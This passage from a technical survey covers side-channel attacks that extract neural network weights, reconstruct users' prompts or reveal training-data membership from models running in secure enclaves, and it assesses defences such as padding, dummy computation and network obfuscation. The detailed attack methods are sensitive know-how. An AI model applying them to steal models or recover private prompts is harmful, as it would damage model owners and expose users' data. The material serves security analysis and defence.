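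The other attack exploited a software flaw. A processor's floating-point unit has settings for precision and rounding, which a program can change before it calls an enclave. Alder, Van Bulck and colleagues (2020), in *Faulty Point Unit*, found that the software that prepares an enclave to run did not always reset these settings, a flaw that affected five of the seven packages they studied. An attacker could therefore silently corrupt calculations and, in some cases, recover the numbers being multiplied. Spielman and colleagues report that the attack recovered weights from a toy neural network written for the experiment.

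Unlike the others, this attack interferes with the calculation instead of only observing it. It also does not require control of the operating system, as Alder and colleagues point out in a longer version of the paper.

### What patches and newer hardware have changed

The floating-point flaw led to patches in Intel's SGX development kit, Microsoft's Open Enclave and the Rust compiler. The power attack has also become harder, because Intel's microcode updates obscure the power readings when SGX is on, according to Park and colleagues.

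HyperTheft depends most on the type of enclave. Under Intel TDX, other software gets only zeros when it tries to read encrypted memory. SGX also denies the host access to the ciphertext, even with full administrator rights. So does TrustZone, which TZ-LLM uses. An attacker with physical access might still read ciphertext from the memory bus of an Intel machine, but SGX on single-socket servers uses encryption whose ciphertext does not repeat.

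The two papers differ on AMD SEV. Yuan and colleagues considered hardware changes impractical for a system already in wide use, and said that vendors had not adopted an earlier proposal to randomise the ciphertext because it was slow. Park and colleagues, writing later, say that a microcode patch can mitigate the technique HyperTheft uses. Anyone assessing an AMD server's exposure therefore has to check its processor and firmware.

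Intel offers AEX-Notify as a defense against single-stepping. It lets an enclave run protective code each time it resumes after an interrupt. This prevents the host from getting the exact instruction counts that Spielman and colleagues relied on, but the host can still observe page faults. AEX-Notify needs a recent processor, and the enclave's developer has to turn it on. Park and colleagues found that Intel's development kit supports it, but most other popular kits, including Gramine and Open Enclave, do not yet.

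### How the attacks compare

The table also includes an attack on ordinary microcontrollers as an example of what a host cannot do through software. In *CSI Neural Network*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) measured the power consumption and electromagnetic radiation of two such chips and estimated weights to within 0.01. A phone's owner could in principle attach similar equipment, and hiding memory requests and job times would not prevent this attack.

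| Attack | Channel | Model | Access needed | What the attacker recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spielman and colleagues | Branches, from page use and instruction counts | 1,200 values in one layer | Control of the host, chosen inputs, source code and architecture | The layer's weights and biases |
| Yuan and colleagues | Unchanged ciphertexts | Image networks such as ResNet, and a stock-price network | Ability to read encrypted memory, and data of a similar type | A surrogate |
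| Zhang and colleagues | Power readings through software | Networks with ReLU | Access to the processor's power readings | Parameters |
| Alder and colleagues | Floating-point settings | Toy network | Ability to call the enclave with altered settings | Weights |
| Batina and colleagues | Physical power and radiation measurements | Small networks on microcontrollers | Measuring equipment at the device | Architecture and weights |

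All these channels depend on the values in a calculation. The attacks are therefore consistent with the claim that sizes and job times reveal only the architecture when the computation treats all values alike. But they show that this claim is much narrower than the claim that an enclave keeps weights secret.

### What would have to change for billions of weights

At 20 runs per weight, the search that Spielman and colleagues used would need about 160 billion runs for Llama-3-8B. At the 78 milliseconds per token calculated for the Jetson computer, those runs would take about 400 years, and single-stepping would make each one far slower. The insurance network's three layers need only about 2,100 multiplications, but each run in the sample log took two thirds of a second, some of which was probably fixed overhead.

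A better method could need far fewer runs. For each token, Llama-3-8B applies its activation function about 459,000 times, 14,336 times in each of its 32 layers. If every application leaked one new bit about the weights, the counting limit would be about 140,000 tokens. No one has shown how to get such useful information from each run, and this is the larger obstacle.

The search requires tiny changes to an input, but a language model's user can choose only among tokens. Each token selects a row of secret numbers from the vocabulary matrix, and the model then rescales those numbers before the first multiplication. Spielman and colleagues say that when a network normalises its inputs, the attacker has to treat the first layer like a deeper one. A transformer would therefore lack the easy first layer that their complete recovery depended on.

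Many of a transformer's matrices also have no activation function directly after them. A branch in the attention softmax could reveal something about the query and key matrices, but much less about the attention output matrix.

In TZ-LLM, single-stepping could reach at most the softmax code, because the matrix multiplications run on the NPU. A useful test would check whether the softmax code takes different branches for different values, and whether the host can observe those branches on TrustZone.

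Copying a large language model from its answers would be simpler than using HyperTheft on it. HyperTheft's generator has an output for every weight in the surrogate, so a surrogate with eight billion weights would need an even larger generator. The attacker would also have to train many complete language models as examples. Using one surrogate per category would be impractical for a model that chooses among 128,256 tokens.

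If most of the model is public, the number of secret weights alone may no longer rule out these attacks. Suppose a company has adapted Llama-3-8B by adding two small matrices to one attention matrix in each layer, one with 8 rows of 4,096 numbers and the other with 4,096 rows of 8. Only these 2.1 million added weights would be secret. At 20 runs per weight and 78 milliseconds per run, the search would take 38 days. This estimate ignores the slowdown from single-stepping and assumes that the attacker can find usable thresholds, which no one has demonstrated for such a model.

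## Experiments in which memory use or running time depends on secret values

Researchers have also obtained weights, prompts and facts about training data by observing a neural network's memory use and running time. In each experiment, at least one premise of the independence argument failed because the program stored some values in less space than others, the hardware processed some numbers faster than others, or the model skipped part of its calculation depending on the data.

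### Outputs that take no space when they are zero

In *Reverse Engineering Convolutional Neural Networks Through Side-Channel Information Leaks* (2018), Hua, Zhang and Suh attacked image networks on an accelerator that keeps its data in main memory. Encryption hides the data, but the attacker can choose the inputs and record the accelerator's reads and writes.

When the accelerator stored every number, these records revealed only the architecture, and not all of it. The layer boundaries were clear, but the amounts of data only limited each layer's possible dimensions. For AlexNet, the first and second layers had two possible configurations each and the fifth had six, which makes 24 candidate networks. The two versions of the second layer show why the ambiguity remained:

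| | AlexNet's actual layer | The other candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Filter width | 5 | 10 |
| Number of filters | 256 | 64 |
| Weights read | 614,400 | 614,400 |
| Size of the output | 13 × 13 × 256, after pooling | 26 × 26 × 64, without pooling |
| Numbers written | 43,264 | 43,264 |

Both versions read and write the same amounts of data. Weerasena and Mishra later told them apart by counting transfers inside the accelerator. A host that only supplies memory cannot count those transfers.

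An attacker may not need to know which candidate is the real network. The 24 candidates for AlexNet classified between 46.5 and 58.8 percent of test images correctly, and AlexNet itself came fourth, at 57.3 percent. For SqueezeNet, a newer network with branches and bypass connections, nine candidates remained if the attacker assumed that its repeated modules were identical. Hua and colleagues found clear differences in accuracy between these nine after three passes through the training data, whereas full training takes about 70.

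The attack exposed the weights only when the accelerator also used zero pruning, which saves memory traffic by not writing the many zeros that ReLU produces. The amount of data written then depends on how many results are positive, which depends on the weights.

Take a neuron with a weight of 0.8 and a bias of −0.4, and suppose that all its inputs except one are zero. Its result before ReLU is 0.8x − 0.4. As the attacker raises x, the accelerator writes nothing for this neuron until x passes 0.5, and then it writes one number more. At that point

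w·x + b = 0

so the weight divided by the bias is −1/0.5, or −2. But a weight of 8 and a bias of −4 would give the same crossing, as would any other pair multiplied by the same positive number, because multiplying zero changes nothing. A threshold at 0.1 would remove this ambiguity. The first neuron would cross it at x = 0.625 and the second at x = 0.5125. Spielman and colleagues could recover full weights because the exponential function gave them several thresholds that were not zero.

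Hua and colleagues therefore exposed weights only relative to the biases. A copy can still work without the true scale, as in the small example layer, but the attacker has to find matching weights for the next layer.

An accelerator that prunes zeros would not by itself expose this leak to a host like the one in TZ-LLM, because the enclave requests its working buffers before it computes the results and must make them large enough for an output without zeros. The host would see the leak if the enclave compressed a result first and then requested just enough memory to hold it.

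### Multiplications that take longer for very small numbers

In *Reverse-Engineering Deep Neural Networks Using Floating-Point Timing Side-Channels*, Gongye, Fei and Wahl (2020) recovered all the weights and biases of a small network from its outputs and the durations of whole layers. The program skipped no multiplications and stored every number in the same amount of space, so the only premise that failed was that the hardware takes the same time to multiply any two numbers.

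The attack exploits subnormal numbers, which are nonzero numbers too small for the ordinary floating-point representation. In the standard 32-bit format, these are numbers smaller in magnitude than about 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸. Many processors handle them with a slower procedure. On an Intel desktop processor, a multiplication normally took 10 cycles, even when multiplying by zero, but it took 124 if its result was subnormal. Security researchers had known about such differences since at least 2015, when Andrysco, Kohlbrenner and colleagues published *On Subnormal Floating Point and Abnormal Timing*. They had used the effect to steal pixels in a web browser, and they warned that the security community had not recognised how complex floating-point arithmetic is.

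To attack a network's first layer, Gongye and colleagues set every input to zero except one, which they made extremely small. Each neuron multiplies this input by its own weight. As the input shrinks, more of the products become subnormal, and each one adds about 114 cycles to the layer's duration. The duration therefore rises in steps, with one step for each weight. If a step appears at an input of 2.36 × 10⁻³⁸, the weight's size is

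1.18 × 10⁻³⁸ / 2.36 × 10⁻³⁸ = 0.5

This gives the sizes of all the weights for one input, but not their signs or the neurons they belong to. The attacker then uses two non-zero inputs and looks for slow additions, which happen when two small products almost cancel and leave a subnormal sum. Since each neuron adds up only its own products, a slow addition shows that two weights belong to the same neuron and whether their signs agree.

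The last step uses the network's answers rather than its timing. The attacker changes the input to one neuron and checks whether the final answer changes. If the answer stays the same, ReLU has set that neuron to zero, so its sum is negative. This gives the true signs, and the point where the neuron switches on gives its bias.

Deeper layers are easier to attack here than they were for Spielman and colleagues, because ReLU, unlike the sigmoid, does not cap its output. Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can usually find inputs that give the second layer one or two chosen values and zeros everywhere else.

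The test network recognised handwritten digits and had two hidden layers of 50 neurons each, with 42,310 weights and biases. Recovering it took less than an hour. At the finest setting, the recovered values for the first layer were 99.9 percent accurate on average, and the copy classified 96.04 percent of test images correctly, the same share as the original.

This experiment contradicts any general claim that job times reveal structure but not weights, because the attacker timed nothing smaller than a layer. It does not show that TZ-LLM leaks in this way, because the network ran outside an enclave, its neurons ran one after another, and the attacker repeated each measurement 100 times. The attacker also knew the architecture, could submit any numbers as inputs and could read the outputs.

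Tokens and rescaling would hinder this attack on a language model as much as the one by Spielman and colleagues, because they make it very hard to get products near 10⁻³⁸. If the NPU multiplies eight-bit integers, the effect cannot occur there, because integers have no subnormal form. Gongye and colleagues point out that programs can also turn off subnormal arithmetic, with some loss of accuracy. They found a weaker effect on an Arm processor. *Subnormal Number Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (2024) applied the idea to networks whose weights can take only two values.

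### A matrix unit that works faster on zeros

Recent Intel server processors contain a matrix unit called AMX (Advanced Matrix Extensions), a small accelerator inside each core. In *THOR*, Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) confirmed that subnormal numbers no longer cause a timing leak on AMX, but found that zeros do. A program with 1,000 AMX multiplications took 54,005 cycles on average when none of the numbers were zero, 45,953 when half were and 38,747 when all were.

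The attack finds which weights are zero. A non-zero input takes longer to process than a zero input only if it is multiplied by a non-zero weight. Dizani and colleagues sent the network random patterns of zero and non-zero inputs, along with a copy of each pattern in which the zeros and non-zeros were swapped, and noted which of the two took longer. Over many patterns, inputs with non-zero weights were non-zero more often in the slower version, while inputs with zero weights were non-zero equally often in both.

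An ordinary program attacked a single-layer network by submitting inputs and timing the responses, without needing the network's answers. After five minutes, its success rate at sorting the network's 64 weights into zero and non-zero was 60 percent, not much better than guessing, but after 50 minutes it had sorted all of them correctly.

The attack therefore reveals whether each weight is zero, but not the values of the nonzero weights. At the same rate, finding the zeros among eight billion weights would take about 12,000 years. Many unpruned language models have few weights that are exactly zero. The timing difference is clearly measurable only when the matrix unit has been idle for a while, which would rarely be the case in the middle of a long multiplication.

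Dizani and colleagues argue that running the network in SGX would not help, because the enclave uses the same matrix unit, but they did not report a test inside an enclave. Their result makes it more important to measure whether job times in TZ-LLM depend on the weights, which has not been done. Wang and colleagues could time the same NPU job with ordinary weights, with zeros and with very small numbers. Closely matching times would support their claim about job times.

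### Idle hardware that reveals a decision

In the remaining experiments, the work the model does depends on the data. This dependence can leak a network's answer as well as its input. In their survey, Mohammadi and colleagues describe a timing attack on networks that skip multiplications by zero. The attacker used the running time to predict how the network had classified its input.

*GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) exploits power gating, which switches off unused parts of a chip. Intel's AMX unit powers down in stages, so a multiplication takes about 50 cycles if the unit has just been working but up to 20,000, or about 10 microseconds, after a long pause. The delay shows only how recently the unit was used, because it does not depend on the numbers being multiplied.

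An attacker who shares a processor core with the network can run one AMX instruction and time it. If it finishes without a delay, the network has probably just used the AMX unit. This reveals something about the network's data if that data determines whether the unit is used. Kalyanapu and colleagues also observed the delay inside SGX enclaves. Intel confirmed the findings, and in June 2024 Lenovo released a firmware update for its servers that mitigates the most serious variants.

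The researchers first tested early exit, using a small image network that stopped after its second layer when its confidence was high enough. They arranged the test so that the short and full paths took essentially the same time, and an attacker could not tell them apart by ordinary timing. The attacker still identified the path in 99.72 percent of cases by checking the state of the AMX unit afterwards.

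The exit point can reveal whether a particular text was in the training data, because models tend to be more confident about examples they have trained on. In one experiment, a 24-layer transformer stopped after the twelfth layer if its confidence passed a threshold. The attacker recognised 78 percent of the training examples and wrongly flagged 16 percent of the others, for an overall accuracy of 81 percent. Better timing would probably not improve the result, since the attacker could already identify the exit point with 100 percent accuracy in this kind of model. The remaining errors occur because confidence is an imperfect sign of whether a text was in the training data.

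To study expert routing, Kalyanapu and colleagues built a model with two experts, one with 24 layers and the other with 10 to 22. The attack's accuracy depended strongly on the difference in their number of layers.

| Difference in layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8 or more | 100% |
| 7 | 98% |
| 6 | 96% |
| 5 | 90% |
| 4 | 82% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 46% |

With a difference of two layers, the attacker did no better than chance. This limits how far the result applies to widely used language models. The experiment was modeled on Mixtral, a well-known mixture-of-experts model, but Mixtral's experts all have the same shape. An attacker who can only tell large experts from small ones would learn nothing about which experts Mixtral had chosen.

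These attacks reveal whether an example was in the training data and which internal choices the model makes for a given input, but none of them exposes weights. Kalyanapu and colleagues also list more than a dozen places in popular software where the use of AMX depends on data or settings, and they built working attacks for some of them. The list includes ggml, the calculation library behind llama.cpp. ggml uses AMX only when it processes more than one item at once, so someone who can observe the AMX unit could probably tell when the model is processing a prompt and when it is generating an answer.

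### Skipped neurons in a protected language model

The most complete attack on a language model in an enclave is *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026), from Yonsei University, where researchers also built ASGARD. The attacker reconstructed users' prompts and the model's answers from a confidential virtual machine protected by Intel TDX, without querying the model or decrypting any memory.

The attack depends on an optimisation in PowerInfer, a program based on llama.cpp for running language models. In a transformer's feed-forward part, each neuron first computes a number from the current vector. If ReLU turns that number into zero, the neuron's weights in the next matrix would only be multiplied by zero, so PowerInfer does not read them. In the ReLU-type models that Jo and colleagues tested, the average neuron was active for 1.5 to 26 percent of tokens, so skipping inactive neurons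 can save a lot of work, but it also makes the choice of weights to read depend on the text.

The host can observe this choice because a neuron's weights take up a lot of memory. In Meta's Llama-2-7B, each neuron has 4,096 two-byte weights in the second matrix, which take up 8,192 bytes, or two full memory pages. The host can therefore tell which neurons were active from a record of which pages were touched.

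First, the host has to find out which page holds which neuron. Jo and colleagues combined three kinds of information that TDX leaves with the host:

- Disk reads show when the virtual machine loads a particular part of the model file. Since the attacker has a copy of the model, its position in the file identifies the neuron.
- Page allocations show which pages the virtual machine has recently added to its memory, where the weights are likely to end up.
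- Page faults show the exact page to which the virtual machine copies the weights from the unprotected buffer it shares with the host.

While the model runs, the host monitors these pages through the controlled channel, so a page fault means the corresponding neuron is active. Faults on pages of program code show where the work for one token ends and work for the next begins, even when several processor cores share the calculation. The host does not need to use single-stepping, which TDX tries to prevent.

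Watching every neuron in the first layer slowed the model by 33 to 114 percent, which a user might notice. Jo and colleagues therefore watched only the most informative neurons, using text from Wikipedia to choose a set whose combined pattern varied as much as possible. In theory, 15 neurons that are either on or off can distinguish 32,768 tokens, slightly more than Llama-2-7B's vocabulary of 32,000, but the attacker needs more because some neurons are rarely active or tend to switch on together. With up to 100 neurons, the slowdown was 3.7 to 7.2 percent. For Google's Gemma-7B, this selection cut page faults per token from about 12,300 to 82.

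The attacker then reconstructs the text on another computer, one token at a time. The public copy of the model ranks the possible next tokens, given the text recovered so far. The attacker computes the pattern of active neurons for each token, starting with the most likely, and accepts the first token whose pattern matches the recording. If several tokens produce the same pattern, the attacker therefore chooses the most likely one.

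Jo and colleagues tested five models with seven or eight billion weights on five collections of text, including medical and legal documents. They measured success with BLEU, a score for how many short word sequences two texts share, with 1 meaning the texts are identical. With 100 neurons, the score was above 0.95 for every model and collection. Most models needed only about 30 neurons to score close to 1. OPT-6.7B, whose neurons are rarely active, needed at least 80.

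The few errors may matter more than the score suggests. Because the attacker prefers likely words, a mistake can look natural, and it can fall on the detail a spy most wants to know. One reconstruction, with 40 neurons, changed the date "19 April 1984" to "19 April 2001", and another, with 30 neurons, replaced November with September. The words after these errors still came out correctly.

### What the SparSEEty attack assumes

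SparSEEty recovers text rather than weights, and it assumes that the attacker already has the weights of the base model. This is realistic if the service runs a public model but not if it runs a secret one. Jo and colleagues suggest that an attacker who lacks the weights but can query the service might record the neuron patterns of known texts and compare them with the victim's, but they did not test this.

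The attacker does not need to know every change a company has made to a public model. The researchers added small private matrices to the attention layers and reconstructed the text with the unmodified base model. Four of the five models scored at least 0.98 with 200 neurons, and the fifth, OPT-6.7B, reached 0.91 with 400. These matrices came from a short, light round of retraining, and heavier changes might alter the neuron patterns more.

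The attack also requires the host to be able to observe which work is skipped. In one test, the most active half of the neurons ran on a GPU, where the attacker could not observe them. Three models remained fully readable from the other half, and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-8B scored 0.90. The score for OPT-6.7B fell to 0.03 because its informative neurons were on the GPU.

Two of the five models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, would not have leaked this way in their normal form. Their activation functions rarely produce an exact zero, so Jo and colleagues made the program drop the smallest half of the values in each layer. Without this change, Llama-3-8B would not leak this way either, because it reads all its feed-forward weights for every token.

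Even an unmodified model makes one memory access that depends on the text, when it looks up a token's row in the vocabulary matrix. In Llama-3-8B's 8-bit format, a row takes 4,352 bytes, slightly more than a page. Each row therefore starts on a different page, and a host that could trace these lookups page by page could identify every token. Jo and colleagues assume the victim has already closed this leak. They also cite TDXRay, an attack that recovers prompts by tracing the earlier table lookups that turn text into tokens. The independence argument for sizes and job times does not cover either leak, because both depend on which pages the program touches.

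In principle, SparSEEty's page faults could also leak information about secret weights. If an attacker knew the prompt but not the weights, each observation would show whether a ReLU neuron's sum was above or below zero. This is the same single threshold that Hua and colleagues used, so it would leave the scale of the weights unknown. The attacker would also have to account for the secret vocabulary and attention matrices that come before the first feed-forward layer. Jo and colleagues did not attempt this attack.

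### Decision trees

For some types of model, the distinction between structure and weights offers no protection. A decision tree consists entirely of a set of tests, their order and their thresholds. Each test compares one input with a stored threshold, and the result determines whether the model takes the left or right branch. An insurer's tree might first test whether a driver is over 25 and then whether the car is worth more than $30,000.

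A host that can follow a decision tree's branches learns the result of each comparison, and by choosing inputs it can narrow down each threshold, much as Spielman and colleagues did. Even the total running time may reveal how many comparisons the tree made before it reached an output. *TrEEStealer* (2026) attacks models of this kind in enclaves. A neural network with expert routing or early exit has a few similar decisions between its large matrix multiplications.

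### What TZ-LLM's job schedule might still show

TZ-LLM's memory requests do not depend on which experts a model chooses, but its NPU jobs still might. In the earlier example, each level sends every token to two of eight experts. Suppose the experts are the same size and have three matrices each.

While the model generates an answer, each level would run six feed-forward jobs per token, whichever experts it chose. All six would take about the same time, and the host's queue contains only empty shadow jobs, so the schedule would be the same for every choice. It would differ only if the experts had different sizes or storage formats, as in the experiment by Kalyanapu and colleagues.

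Prompt processing is less regular because programs usually collect all the tokens for one expert and process them together, so an expert that receives no tokens needs no jobs. For a short prompt, the host could count how many different experts each level used. That number is between two and eight, so the host learns at most 2.8 bits per level, or about 90 bits for a model with 32 levels.

The durations would give the host little extra information for short prompts. At the rates calculated earlier for the Jetson computer, a matrix job takes about the same time for any batch of up to roughly 400 tokens. An average expert receives a quarter of the tokens, so it would reach this limit with a prompt of about 1,600 tokens. Above the limit, a longer job would mean that an expert had received more tokens. If the program always ran the experts in the same order, the host could estimate how many tokens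 each one had processed.

These counts could reveal something about the router, the small matrix that scores the experts, because its weights determine which experts process each token. A router for eight experts and vectors of 4,096 numbers has only 32,768 weights per layer. An attacker who tried many prompts could learn which experts scored higher than others, but not the scores themselves. It is unclear how much of the router an attacker could reconstruct this way.

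Early exit would be easier to observe, since the host would only have to count jobs rather than probe a power state. If the model's confidence depended on its training data as strongly as in the transformer test, the host could make similar guesses about whether an input was in the training data.

Speculative decoding also makes the schedule vary. A small model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them together and keeps those consistent with its own predictions. Jo and colleagues cite work showing that side channels can distinguish successful proposals from failed ones and leak information about prompts. In TZ-LLM, if the enclave requested memory in small enough steps, the host might be able to infer how many tokens each check had produced by watching the key-value cache grow.

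Sparse inference would be most dangerous if an enclave used it to save memory as well as computation. Jo and colleagues mention systems that avoid reading inactive neurons from disk, which would be attractive on a phone, where loading the weights takes seconds. But the host handles TZ-LLM's file reads, so if the enclave loaded only the active neurons, the host could identify them from the position of each read. The host would not need page faults to do this, so TrustZone's protected page tables would not prevent it.

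## Tests of dummy loading, dummy computation and other defences

Wang and colleagues suggest dummy loading and dummy computation as defences for TZ-LLM. Whether these would work depends on what the dummies have to hide, how the enclave selects them and how many times the host can observe the enclave. Most of the overhead can be calculated for Llama-3-8B because its layout is regular.

### What the dummies would have to hide

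The host in a system like TZ-LLM could learn something from the size of each memory request, the total size, the duration of each job, the number of jobs and the gaps between them. Hiding each of these requires a different method. The overheads in this table are calculated from the model's matrix sizes, not measured. The loading time assumes flash storage delivers 2 GB per second, the speed Wang and colleagues report for their board.

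| What the host records | Possible disguise | Calculated cost for Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each request | Pack the weights into blocks of 64 MiB | 54 MiB of unused space |
| Total size | Add 2 GB of dummy weights | 2 GB of memory and storage, and about 1 second of loading |
| Duration of each job | Pad every matrix job to the length of the largest in its layer | 1.9 times the matrix work |
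| Duration of each job | Cut every matrix into tiles of 4.2 million weights | About 8 times as many jobs |
| Number of jobs | Run eight dummy layers | 23 percent more matrix work per token |
| Gaps between jobs | Start jobs at fixed intervals | Depends on the longest gap |

Hiding request sizes adds the least overhead. In the 8-bit format, the weights fill slightly more than 127 blocks of 64 MiB (67 million bytes each), so the enclave would request 128 and waste less than 1 percent. It would have to pack the tensors end to end across block boundaries. If each matrix started a new block, the model would need 242 blocks, almost twice the memory. The enclave would also have to read the encrypted file in pieces of one fixed size, because the host handles those reads. Fixed blocks would also partly hide the growth of the key-value cache, since one block holds the cache for 512 tokens at 128 KB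 per token.

The host could still count 128 blocks, which gives the model's size to within 1 percent. Adding 2 GB of dummy weights would change the count, but a host that knew about the addition could subtract it. Dummy weights hide a model's size only if they bring models of different sizes to the same total. A model with three billion weights would need about 5.3 GB of dummies to match Llama-3-8B, and loading them would take 2.7 seconds. The file would have to contain the dummies too, since the host would notice if the enclave read the same part of it twice.

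### Padding jobs or cutting them up

The seven matrices in a layer have 218 million weights in total. Padding each one to the size of a feed-forward matrix, 58.7 million weights, would raise the total to 411 million, 1.9 times as many. The key and value jobs would each take 14 times as long. The vocabulary matrix at the top of the model is nine times as large as a feed-forward matrix, so the program would have to split it into nine jobs. At the speed calculated earlier for the Jetson computer, generating a token would take about 143 milliseconds instead of 78.

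Instead of running dummy work, the enclave could save power by leaving the NPU idle after each job until a fixed time has passed. But in TZ-LLM the host controls the NPU's clock, and could slow it until the large jobs overran the fixed time while the small ones still fitted. Dummy work avoids this weakness because it would slow down along with the real work.

Tiling avoids most of the wasted work. A key or value matrix is exactly one tile of 4.2 million weights, a square attention matrix is four, and a feed-forward matrix is 14, so each layer becomes 52 equal jobs without padding. The vocabulary matrix needs another 126 jobs, the last only a quarter full. The NPU would run 1,790 jobs per token instead of 225. If TZ-LLM's overhead for sharing the NPU grew in proportion, generation could take up to about 40 percent longer. The host could still multiply the number of jobs by the tile size to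 get how many weights the model uses per token.

The gaps between jobs are a bigger problem, because the NPU has to wait while the CPU computes attention and other steps between the matrices. If the NPU ran the tiles of each matrix without a break, they would arrive in groups of 6 (query, key and value), 4 (attention output), 28 (the first two feed-forward matrices) and 14 (the third). A host that counted the tiles in each group would recover much of what the tiling was meant to hide. To prevent this, the enclave would have to fill the gaps with dummy jobs or start every job on a fixed schedule. Attention takes longer as the text grows, so a fixed schedule would have to allow for the longest text.

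Dummy layers would hide the true number of layers. A transformer layer adds its results to the vector that passes through it, so the program can run an extra layer and discard the results without affecting the answer. The memory requests have to match the larger number of layers. Eight dummy layers with their own weights would take 1.9 GB. If the enclave reused real weights instead, the host would see jobs for 40 layers but memory for 32. Filling the dummy layers with zeros could also reveal them, because some hardware, such as Intel's AMX unit, multiplies zeros faster.

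A simpler option, which needs no dummy computation, is to give the enclave the NPU for a whole layer at a time. The host could then measure only one duration per layer instead of seven. On the Jetson, other apps would wait at least 2.3 milliseconds for each layer during generation, or about 13 milliseconds during a prompt of 2,048 tokens. This would hide the sizes of the matrices, but the host could still work out the number of layers by counting 32 similar turns.

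### Why random noise wears off

Instead of padding every job to the same length, an enclave could add a random amount of dummy work to each one, but a host that can observe jobs repeatedly can remove much of this noise.

The enclave could add dummy work that lengthens every job by a random time between 0 and 1 millisecond. On the Jetson, a job with one of the square attention matrices normally takes 0.17 milliseconds, and an answer of 100 tokens contains 6,400 of them. Averaging their durations would leave a random error of about 0.004 milliseconds. If the model's width were 4,224 instead of 4,096, each job would take 0.011 milliseconds longer, so the host could probably tell the two widths apart if it knew the average delay. It could also use the shortest job, because dummy work can only lengthen a job and at least one of the 6,400 is likely to have had almost no delay. The delays would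 raise the time per token from 78 to about 190 milliseconds.

Constant padding does not weaken with repeated observation, because the host sees the same number each time. Noise did little against DeepSniffer, the attack that learns to recognise layers from memory traffic. *NeuroUnlock* (Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues, 2022) cites a test in which random noise of 5 to 30 percent raised the attack's error rate only from 0.08 to 0.16. The error rate is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct the attacker's list of layers, divided by the true number of layers.

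A developer can also disguise the network once, before releasing it. Averaging over many runs does not help an attacker see through this disguise, because the disguise is the same in every run. Most of the defences researchers have tested are of this kind.

### Added layers and decoy processes against DeepRecon

Hong and colleagues tested two defences against DeepRecon, their own cache attack, in which the attacker is an ordinary program and not the host.

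The first defence adds layers that do not change the result and splits some paths through the network in two. Hong and colleagues applied it to three of the 16 blocks in ResNet50, an image network. Across 173 components, such as convolutions and activation functions, the attacker's errors rose from about 3 to 29, while the running time rose from 17.9 to 24.0 seconds. With only three blocks changed, most of the architecture remained readable.

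The other defence runs a tiny decoy network at the same time as the real one. This causes errors because DeepRecon's attacker can tell that some program has called a library function, but not which program. Depending on the decoy, the number of errors rose to between 1,283 and 2,211, and the running time rose to between 23.8 and 26.3 seconds.

This success depends on the attacker not knowing where each call came from. A host schedules the enclave's threads and jobs, so it could ignore a decoy that ran outside the enclave. A decoy inside the enclave would be harder to separate from the real network, but the two would compete for protected memory and the NPU.

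### Disguising a network with NeurObfuscator

*NeurObfuscator* (Li, He and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that disguises a network automatically. The tool combines eight changes that alter the network's timing and memory use but not its answers. It can split a layer into smaller ones and join their results, insert a layer that passes its input through unchanged, or duplicate some of a layer's channels and adjust the next layer to compensate. It can also add zeros to a result, which is the simplest form of dummy computation.

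Making these changes throughout the network would slow it considerably. Splitting a layer in two makes it 21 to 27 percent slower, and adding a parallel layer of zeros makes it 70 to 130 percent slower. The tool therefore searches for the combination that most misleads a simulated attacker within a time limit set by the user.

For ResNet-18, a network that classifies photographs, the tool raised the attacker's error rate to 2.44 while adding only 2 percent to the running time. At that rate, correcting the attacker's list would take 44 changes. In a separate test on one convolutional layer, the attacker mistook 64 input and 128 output channels for 207 and 93, and the layer also took 2 percent longer to run.

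Li and colleagues considered three levels of access. The weakest attacker gets the exact duration of each operation, which is close to what TZ-LLM's host can record. The next also gets the amount of memory traffic, and the strongest gets readings from the GPU's cache counters. On undisguised image networks, the attacker with only durations had an error rate of 0.18 to 0.30, while the strongest made almost no mistakes. Li and colleagues therefore used only the strongest attacker when they tested ResNet-18. An attacker in the position of TZ-LLM's host would have less information than that about an image network, but a transformer's repeated layers are much easier to infer from durations.

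The simulated attacker had learned from 6,000 random networks without any disguise, so it treated every layer it detected as genuine. This was an important handicap, because an attacker who knows about the tool can prepare for it.

### Learning to remove the disguise

Ahmadi and colleagues built an attack called NeuroUnlock to exploit this. The attacker downloads the disguising tool and applies it to many random networks. Each network gives a pair of layer lists: the original, and the one that the ordinary attack reads from the disguised network. The attacker then trains a translation model, of a kind once used for human languages, to turn the disguised list back into the original.

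The average error rate fell from 0.62 to 0.2 on 200 random networks disguised with NeurObfuscator. The attacker had privileged access to the GPU, including its performance counters, and could run the victim network and read its outputs. NeurObfuscator's code is public, and although the victim's owner might keep the tool secret, a defence that many companies use is unlikely to stay secret for long.

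Ahmadi and colleagues also proposed a defence against NeuroUnlock, called ReDLock. For each layer, it decides at random whether to apply each of three kinds of change. It produces 20 disguised versions this way and keeps the one that most misleads the ordinary attack. NeuroUnlock's translation model then has no regular pattern to learn. The randomness is part of the released network, so an attacker cannot average it out by watching more runs.

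A year later, the same group took a different approach in *DNN-Alias* (Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues, 2023), where they try to make a network's layers look alike. Their tool searches for changes that reduce the spread of the layers' running times and memory use. Of these methods, it is the closest to padding every job to a constant. The table compares all three tools on four standard image networks.

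| Tool | Error rate of the ordinary attack | Error rate after NeuroUnlock | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurObfuscator | 0.64 | 0.31 | 1.37 times the original |
| ReDLock | 0.74 | 0.64 | About 2 times the original |
| DNN-Alias | 1.8 | 0.9 | Limits of 1.2 and 1.6 times the original |

Both papers treat an error rate of about 1 or more as safe. By that standard, ReDLock fails and DNN-Alias is borderline, with a reported rate of 0.9 in the paper's results and 1.1 in its introduction. On ResNet-20, DNN-Alias reduced the spread of the layers' running times by only 32 percent, so an attacker could still distinguish some layers. True constant padding would leave no information in the durations for NeuroUnlock to translate, but it would add more overhead.

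Disguising a network's architecture may not stop the attack it is meant to stop. In the NeuroUnlock experiments, the attacker used the stolen architecture to prepare altered images that would fool the victim, VGG-11. Almost none of the images prepared with the disguised architecture worked. After NeuroUnlock removed the disguise, the success rate rose as high as 75 percent. But an attacker who ignored the side channel and prepared the images on ResNet-34, a public network, succeeded 88 percent of the time. VGG-11 is a well-known design, so this result may not apply to a truly unusual network.

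### When the decoy is worth stealing

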